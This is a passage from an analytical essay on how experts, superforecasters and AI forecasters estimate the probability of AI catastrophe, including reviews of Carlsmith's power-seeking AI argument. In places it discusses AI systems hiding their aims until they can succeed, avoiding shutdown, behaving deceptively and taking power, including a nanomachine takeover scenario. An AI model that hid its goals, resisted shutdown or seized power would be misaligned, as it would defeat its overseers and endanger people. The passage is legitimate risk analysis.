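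Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the risks they knew about. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the mean number of points for the catastrophic level, which serves as a probability.

| Type of risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
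|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 types at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. They gave environmental harm 12%, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, which would be very surprising if they had been thinking of human extinction.

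The probabilities can't be combined into a total either, because the risk categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons. Treating the risks as independent would ignore this overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and the other six had 5%, it would put the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years at 1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or 89%. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against any such total. The experts never gave the single "10% chance of catastrophic harm" that appeared in news reports.

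Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because few general forecasters know enough to compare 24 technical risks. They accept that specialists may be worse calibrated than practised forecasters, and that those who volunteer for the study may be more worried than their colleagues. They invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 20% of these completed the survey. Others joined through an open form. Between 34 and 163 people rated each type of risk.

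The researchers also had trouble with the scale. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test showed that some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. The change left a gap between two levels, so a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They also doubt that the different kinds of harm placed at the same level are equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Two experts could have given 20 points to the same level when one was picturing a costly cyberattack and the other the end of democracy.

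The comparison with the tournament is therefore loose. The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%, and Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their lower threshold. Their introduction reports the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%, but that is the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

### AI systems as forecasters

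A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), asks AI systems for the forecasts. The economist Tim Harford described it in a Financial Times column in September 2026. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, is one of the people behind it. AIRO's AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause harms of different sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest harm at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050.

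Harford reports two of these as upper limits, which makes them hard to compare with human forecasts. "Less than 5%" could mean either the tournament superforecasters' 0.73% for 2050 or an estimate of 4%. He doesn't say which AI systems produce the forecasts, what information they receive or how AIRO combines their answers.

He thinks grading harms by size helps because people will be able to observe the smaller ones and may learn from them about the larger ones. How much they can learn depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get bigger. If the chance of an event that kills at least x people is proportional to 1/x, an event that kills at least 830 million is 830,000 times rarer than one that kills at least a thousand. If it is proportional to 1/√x, the larger event is only about 900 times rarer. A few years of data on small disasters might not be enough to tell these patterns apart.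 The largest disasters could also have different causes, for example if most small ones are accidents and the largest would come from a system that resists being stopped.

AI forecasters have become very good at ordinary questions. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still beat AI models but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In early September, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest between people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author talked to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such questions.

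When the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before the blog post, they were significantly less accurate than on ordinary questions and did not seem to fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI forecasters are still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. This matters for a forecast of catastrophe by 2050, which depends largely on what would happen if AI became much more capable than people. An AI forecaster could predict elections and share prices well and still answer that conditional question badly.

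The researchers also wrote that an AI forecaster told to assume rapid AI progress raises its probabilities for every question about AI, without really working out what would follow from the assumption. If AI forecasters answered LEAP's questions this way, they too would give a higher risk for rapid progress than for slow progress, but the size of the difference would mean very little.

To measure these skills separately, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can save a game and replay it many times from that point, with and without a single change, to see how often each outcome occurs. They can then compare an AI system's conditional forecasts with those frequencies, and test whether the system can tell what the change caused from what merely tends to accompany it.

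## Can an estimate be tested before the outcome is known?

Researchers can replay a game of Freeciv but not the century, so deciding whether 0.1% or 10% is the better estimate of the probability of extinction requires another kind of evidence.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Suppose two people forecast the same series of unlikely disasters. One gives each disaster a 0.1% chance and the other gives it 1%. Whenever a disaster fails to happen, the first person had given that result a probability of 99.9% and the second 99%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the first person. Here it is only 1.009. If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply, so after n questions on which nothing happens the total is

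(0.999 / 0.99)^n

A ratio of 20 to 1 would be fairly strong evidence. Reaching it takes ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 331 questions.

| Forecasts to compare | Ratio for each disaster that doesn't happen | Questions needed for 20 to 1 | Ratio if one disaster happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 1.009 | about 331 | 10 to 1 for the higher forecast |
| 1% and 10% | 1.1 | about 32 | 10 to 1 for the higher forecast |
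| 10% and 50% | 1.8 | about 6 | 5 to 1 for the higher forecast |

In the first row, a single disaster would cancel out the evidence from about 250 questions on which nothing happened. The questions also have to be independent, because if the same failure would cause all 331 disasters, the questions provide only as much evidence as one.

Forecasts of extinction can't be tested on a series of past cases, because nobody could look back on a case in which it happened. If humanity survives the century, that will be evidence for the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962/0.97). Scoring the forecasts every year wouldn't help, because the yearly ratios would multiply to the same 1.03.

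High probabilities with early dates are much easier to test. If humanity survived past the end of 2030, the evidence would favor a forecaster who had given extinction by then a 10% chance over one who had given it 90%, by a factor of nine. But Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional on someone building superhuman AI and has no date, so survival until 2031 would count against it only if someone had built such an AI by then.

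### Accuracy on short-range questions

Another approach is to check whether the people who give these estimates have been right about other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament. The 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

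Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the results, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this and to the scores that language models achieved on three benchmarks:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
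|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If each group were one forecaster and the four results were independent, the product of the likelihood ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as one test, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

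The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

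Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This makes it harder to use the results to judge estimates of catastrophe, because a method that always predicts no change would also score well on extinction in every year before it happened.

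The institute then checked whether the participants who predicted short-range events most accurately gave higher or lower probabilities of long-run disaster. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people who did well at reciprocal scoring, because that case relied partly on such people also being better at predicting short-range events.

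A correlation near zero between short-range forecasting scores and beliefs about risk doesn't prove that skill at short-range forecasting is irrelevant. Luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions and would hide a moderate link. Even a strong correlation would show only what good short-range forecasters believe about 2100, and they might be wrong.

People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. By a rough calculation from their own answers to the survey after the tournament, superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 should raise their estimates of extinction about fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%. That is still half the 2% that AI experts gave without assuming AGI by 2070. The experts had also been surprised by AI progress, so their estimates should rise too.

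This calculation corrects the superforecasters' view of how soon AGI will arrive, but keeps their view of how dangerous it would be. The olympiad result is little help in judging the danger, since a system can solve hard mathematics problems without seeking power. The superforecasters may have made both judgements by assuming that dramatic change is unlikely, which is a reason for some suspicion of their view of the danger. But the same habit made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture.

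Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares a later set of forecasts with the results. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that they did not extrapolate existing trends and expected AI companies to be more reluctant to report high hacking scores.

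More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to write forecasting questions that would test people's views of extinction, which most forecasting questions were never meant to do. The team, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, using the tournament's definition of extinction. They then suggested events that had at least a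 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030, and that would change their estimate a lot. They picked the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and usually did the same for two later dates. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and people who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers used both to choose most of the 13 questions in the main survey, where participants were to spend about 20 minutes on each. The same eight superforecasters answered all 13, and 11 experts answered a few each. The groups started far apart, with mean probabilities of extinction of 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts.

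A question is valuable if its answer is likely to move a person's estimate a long way. Write U for extinction from AI by 2100 and c for the earlier event. McCaslin and colleagues measured the size of a move from probability p to probability q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if the estimate stays the same, and it grows as q moves away from p. The value of information is the average size of the move, weighted by how likely each answer is:

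P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

Someone who is almost sure about U has little left to learn, so the researchers divided the expected reduction in uncertainty by the most that person could learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether U will happen. For a person with probability p, that maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The ratio is the share of the person's uncertainty that the question would remove on average.

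One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. This person thought there was a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would lock a large number of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel or other parts of normal life. If that happened, their estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. If it did not, consistency requires the estimate to fall to about 0.05%. The value of information is then

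0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.0020

The maximum for someone at 0.1% is 0.0079, so the question would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty. The question scores well even though the event is very unlikely, because half of the person's total risk comes from worlds where the event happens.

The highest-scoring questions were different for the two groups:

| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
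|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of parts of normal life | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
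| Experts say that small groups could soon afford to make a pathogen capable of causing extinction | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, aligning it looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No capable, aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

These scores are fragile. The person in the worked example accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6%, and the other seven average about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The first round of filtering also worked badly for the experts. Their second most informative question for 2030 was one that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half.

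For superforecasters, the method's new questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites, such as whether AI would pass a well-known version of the Turing test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a separate project that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. It found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes either.

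Yet even the best questions would remove very little uncertainty soon. The most informative question with a 2030 deadline would remove 1.3% of the experts' uncertainty on average. The only two that would remove more than 10% have a deadline of 2070. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk for every combination of answers to four top questions. If the alarming event in each of the four happened, their average probability would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the 16.8% that the experts gave before any of these events had happened.

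None of the 13 questions in the main survey reaches its deadline before 2030. A question can get a "yes" sooner, but an early "yes" may mean less than forecasters had in mind. The question about costly incidents in which an AI system deceives people would also get a "yes" if a leading AI company publicly reported that its own system had behaved deceptively, even in a routine test that harmed nobody. On average, superforecasters said that a "yes" would make extinction about three times as likely, but they probably would not triple their estimates because of a test report. The question about shutting down a system that seeks power also has a low bar, since the system need only have cost $5 million to develop. In October 2024, 12 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave a "yes" a 70% chance.

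McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the answers are known, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. This could show whether people understand their own beliefs, but not that their new estimates are correct, because someone who moved to 10% as predicted might still be wrong.

### Smaller harms as warnings

Smaller disasters could provide more data for testing an estimate, because a large disaster may begin the same way as a small one. If AI systems had to cause serious accidents before they could cause a catastrophe, a long period without accidents would be evidence that a catastrophe was less likely.

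An estimate of the probability of catastrophe can fall much more after a period without an accident than it would rise after an accident. If catastrophe C can happen only after an accident A, then P(C given A) = P(C) / P(A). LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm by 2050. Someone who agrees, and who gives catastrophe by then a 5% chance, can raise that 5% to no more than 8% when such a harm occurs. If 2050 arrives without one, their estimate for the period falls to zero.

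But accidents also prompt governments to act, as some of LEAP's forecasters expected. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, there is a 60% chance of a serious accident before any catastrophe, and if it isn't, the chance of a serious accident is 10%. Suppose also that governments always respond to an accident. If AI is dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 30% without their response and 5% with it, and if AI is safe, the chance is zero.

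| | Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 20% | 3% |
| After an accident | 60% | 3% |
| If there is no accident | 10% | 3% |

The accident triples the chance that AI is dangerous but doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, because the government response reduces the risk in a dangerous world by exactly enough to offset the increase. If the response cut that risk only to 15%, the accident would raise the chance of catastrophe to 9%. If the response cut the risk to 1%, the accident would lower the chance of catastrophe to 0.6%. Using accidents to estimate the chance of catastrophe therefore also requires some idea of how well governments will respond.

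The superforecasters' top question requires a weak response as well as a million deaths. The expert who suggested the question about people being locked out of normal life had also specified a weak response, but the final wording left that condition out. The answer could therefore be "yes" even if governments quickly fixed the problem, which the expert might have found reassuring.

How much an accident helps to test an estimate also depends on the kind of accident. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's forecasters most often expected the first major harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Neither would reveal much about whether a system would try to take power. A system that hid its aims until it could succeed might cause no accidents beforehand, so a decade without accidents would do little to reassure people who worry mainly about this.

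### Checking for coherence

Some mistakes can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance, gives a warning event a 20% chance, and says that extinction would have a 10% chance if the warning event happened. The chance of both is then 20% × 10%, or 2%, which is more than the 1% they gave extinction overall. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

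McCaslin and colleagues checked every answer in their survey for consistency and asked people to revise the ones that failed. They followed up with anyone whose answers were still inconsistent at the end. They report that forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent conditional probabilities, even though many had long forecasting experience. The check is therefore useful, but it doesn't show which number is wrong. The person in the example could make their answers consistent by raising 1% to 3%, lowering 20% to 5% or lowering 10% to 2%.

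Coherence also applies to changes over time. People who expect their estimate to be higher next year, on average, should raise it now. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who estimated the combinations roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. Unforeseen evidence could easily explain two increases. If a group's estimates kept rising year after year, that would begin to suggest its members had been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

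These checks can't show that an estimate is accurate. The experts and the superforecasters went through the same test for the conjunction fallacy, but their averages were 16.8% and 0.25%, a 67-fold difference. Suppose the person in the example settles on 3% for extinction, with 10% if the warning event happens and 1.25% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent, since 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 3%. Dividing all three by ten gives 0.3%, 1% and 0.125%, which are equally coherent.

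## What happened when outsiders reviewed an estimate?

A coherence check only tests whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other, so other people have to examine the reasons behind them. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI has the fullest published record of this kind of review. Two groups have gone through the report premise by premise and given their own probabilities.

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, solicited the first reviews. Carlsmith published them with some replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (December 2021), and later additions brought the total to twelve. Four of the reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares have worked on AI risk. A software engineer on an AI research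 team and an academic computer scientist stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

### The first reviewers' numbers

The table leaves out premise 2, that there are strong incentives to build such systems, and premise 6, that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. Most reviewers' probabilities for these two premises were closer together.

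| Reviewer | 1. Possible by 2070 | 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity loses power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 90% | 95% | 95% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| **Carlsmith** | **65%** | **40%** | **65%** | **40%** | **5%** |
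| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest, and the reviewers disagree about more than one premise. Even without Thorstad's review and that of the computer scientist, who may have misread a premise, the probabilities given for premise 1 range from 10% to 90% and those for premise 4 from 10% to 95%.

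Two people can also give the same total while disagreeing about almost everything behind it. Wallace and the software engineer both gave 2%, so a survey that collected only p(doom) would have missed their disagreement. Wallace thought the technology unlikely to arrive by 2070, partly because he suspected that people can't build such systems without understanding their goals. His other credences imply a 17% chance of catastrophe if it did arrive. The engineer was nearly sure that it would arrive but expected small accidents to teach developers how to avoid large ones, which implies a 2.5% chance of catastrophe if it did. If the technology appeared next year, Wallace should therefore think catastrophe about seven times as likely as the engineer would.

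Several reviewers' credences multiplied to a probability that differed from what they believed. In a comment on *Reviews of Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk*, Garfinkel wrote that his 0.4% surprised him and that he would have expected a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the long list of premises had lowered his answer, and Carlsmith agreed that it might have. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, citing the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's rough figures for the six premises multiply to 69%, below the 77% he got from three premises. All three gaps are in the direction that critics of decomposition predict, but they don't show whether the product or the direct judgement is more accurate.

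### Soares's review

Soares's and Thorstad's estimates were at opposite ends of the table, and both have explained why at length. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that an AI system mainly needs better thinking to overpower humanity, and that a modest improvement in thinking can bring a sudden increase in power. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. His example of overwhelming power is a system that designs nanomachines, which spread unnoticed into everybody's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing, but added that it is harder to describe a takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking ability.

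On premise 1, Soares said people used to argue that human-level AI was far away because AI could not do particular things, such as recognise images or play Go. AI systems had since done them, and he thought sceptics could no longer name comparable hurdles. Carlsmith replied that people can name the hurdles in a problem only if they understand it well enough. He said neuroscientists have made impressive progress for 50 years and may still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain.

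Soares thinks things can go wrong even if making AI safe isn't extraordinarily difficult. It only has to take longer than the time between one team building a dangerous system and somebody releasing one. He expects people in that period to be under pressure and to act badly, for example by retraining a system until it stops showing signs of hostile plans and then assuming the plans are gone. Carlsmith expects developers to have years of practice on weaker systems that already pose the real problem. He also thinks the head of an AI company who saw a system planning to kill everyone would do more than order retraining.

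Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most sharply about whether a smaller AI disaster would come first and prompt governments to act. Soares thinks that few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a warning of that size may never come. If it did, he expects governments would fail to act on it. He wrote that the coronavirus pandemic was a $10 trillion warning, and bet that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction. He imagined an AI system that kills 50 million people before governments stop it by turning off the internet, and predicted research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares accepted that such a disaster might be enough,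 but thought it very unlikely that a system could do that much damage without being able to do more.

This exchange may have affected Carlsmith's estimate. He wrote that he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses all power might be more closely related than he had assumed. Raising his probability for that premise from 40% to 80% would bring his total to 10.3%, and six months after Soares's comments appeared, he announced that his total was above 10%. He didn't say why, so the connection is a guess.

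### Thorstad's case

Thorstad's objection in 2021 was that Carlsmith had not given enough positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will seek power because it helps with nearly all of them. He was also sceptical that any loss of power would be permanent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the first objection by separating three claims:

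- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim does not imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim, which is even stronger than the second.

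One defence of the third claim is that developers will give AI systems the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree, but argues that some wrong goals would be harmless, such as valuing green tea slightly too much. He thinks the standard examples of systems learning wrong goals, such as an agent that collected keys when it should have been opening chests, involve very simple systems, and that language models understand far more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

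The test is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do because, as Thorstad himself notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. The test does count against an older worry that such a system would take an instruction literally because it did not understand what people meant.

He also examines a mathematical defence of instrumental convergence that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or stay permanently in whichever of three other states it prefers. If the four states all have different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible orderings, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result and conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of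 others.

Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 15. By the same reasoning, 80% of the agents would now choose to stay in Dreamland forever. If that is true, the danger is easy to remove. If it's false, because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to how real agents behave.

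Dreamland is a good objection to treating the theorem as evidence about real AI systems, but it doesn't support a credence of 0.1% in premise 3. Thorstad concluded in 2026 that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Someone can accept this and still think there is a 5% or 20% chance that they would. His total depends almost entirely on how far below those figures he goes. If he gave 5% to both premise 3 and premise 5 and kept his other answers, his total would be 500 times higher, or about 0.01%.

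### The superforecasters' review

The Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the second review in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the cost when FTX collapsed. It describes a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, to review Carlsmith's report and make forecasts about AGI.

Twenty-one superforecasters took part, some with expertise in AI. They filled in the same questionnaire as the first reviewers, giving a credence and written reasons for each premise. They also answered an extra question about whether the product of their credences differed from the probability they would have given directly. They worked alone at first. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and other superforecasters added forecasts. In May 2023 everyone had a last chance to revise, and the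 medians of the final forecasts became the result.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
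| **Stated overall probability** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument a higher combined probability than he did, and the last three a much lower one. Their medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three, their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his credences. They expected people to build dangerous systems but then keep them from doing much harm, or at least recover from it.

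The superforecasters' stated total is about five times the product of their medians. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a group's median total can differ from the product of its medians. Suppose three people give two premises 10% and 80%, 80% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the three totals are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median total is 8%. The superforecasters may also, like Garfinkel, have expected a higher product than their probabilities gave.

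In the supplementary questions, they gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of both. This should be higher than the 1% because it covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't satisfy all six of Carlsmith's premises. The two figures are compatible if the later dates or other routes account for the extra 1.4 percentage points. The total risk by 2200 must be higher still, because the 2.4% excludes cases where AGI arrives after 2070.

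The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% for premise 1. Carlsmith's definition is less demanding than the one for AGI, since his systems need to outperform people only at some tasks that bring power. He accepted that the two answers are technically consistent, but wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap. If some of the superforecasters pictured different technology when they answered the two sets of questions, comparing the 1% with the 2.4% can't test either estimate.

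### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith said that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not heavily, for three reasons. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers without arguments that persuaded him, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

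The last reason is valid only if Carlsmith expected roughly this result. Suppose he started at 10%, and would have gone up to 16% if the superforecasters had given numbers similar to his or higher. If he thought there was a 75% chance that their numbers would be lower, then seeing lower numbers should move him only to 8%, because his possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10% (0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16%). If he thought the chance was 50%, it should move him to 4%. Carlsmith made this point about himself, and said that he would probably have expected lower numbers but had not written down a forecast beforehand. Even if he did expect lower numbers, he may not have expected the superforecasters' credence in premise 5 to be an eighth of his own.

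Carlsmith's doubts about the superforecasters' record have held up well. When the 2022 tournament was later scored, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run disaster. But Carlsmith has no record on long-run questions either, so both estimates deserve less weight. The usual complaint that superforecasters underestimate AI progress explains little of the difference between the estimates, because they gave premise 1 a higher probability than he did.

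Carlsmith's remaining reason to doubt the forecasters' numbers was that he found their written arguments unpersuasive. But he also pointed out that much of the disagreement may be about how heavily to weigh considerations that everybody already knows. Good forecasters may be better at this than other people without being able to explain how. If so, their unpersuasive explanations are only weak evidence that their numbers are wrong.

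He had a better case for keeping his own estimate of premise 6. Whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take permanent control is largely an ethical question, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. But replacing their 40% for this premise with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap between their product and his comes from premises 4 and 5, which are about what AI systems and people will do.

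### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change this estimate or its forecasts of when AGI would arrive. FTX's bankruptcy in November ended the contest before the deadline for entries.

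Paying for changes of mind gives critics a strong reason to look for what the funder has missed. But it rewards whatever persuades the judges, whether or not it is true, and the judges were the people whose views were being challenged. Large changes should also be rare. If someone's probabilities are coherent, their current estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 15% can therefore expect at most a 20% chance of moving to 75% or more, because 20% of 75% is already 15%. So if nobody had won the largest prize, that would not have shown that the judges were stubborn.

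Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. The winners included Freitas-Groff's study of reference classes and Alex Bates's proposal to replace the single credences in Carlsmith's argument with ranges. An essay could win by changing the judges' probabilities, clarifying a concept or showing which further research would help. These criteria made it easier to reward good work that was inconclusive, but outsiders can learn little from the awards about what Open Philanthropy came to believe.

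### What reviewers could and could not check

The reviewers were good at finding unclear concepts. Garfinkel and Carlsmith argued about whether a simple neural network can plan, and found that they meant different things by the word. Carlsmith counted a system as planning if it runs something like a simulation and acts on the result. Garfinkel also required that the system be able to improve its decision by running more simulations, without further training, as a chess player does by thinking longer about a move. Carlsmith agreed that the second kind of system is more worrying but said that his argument needs only the first.

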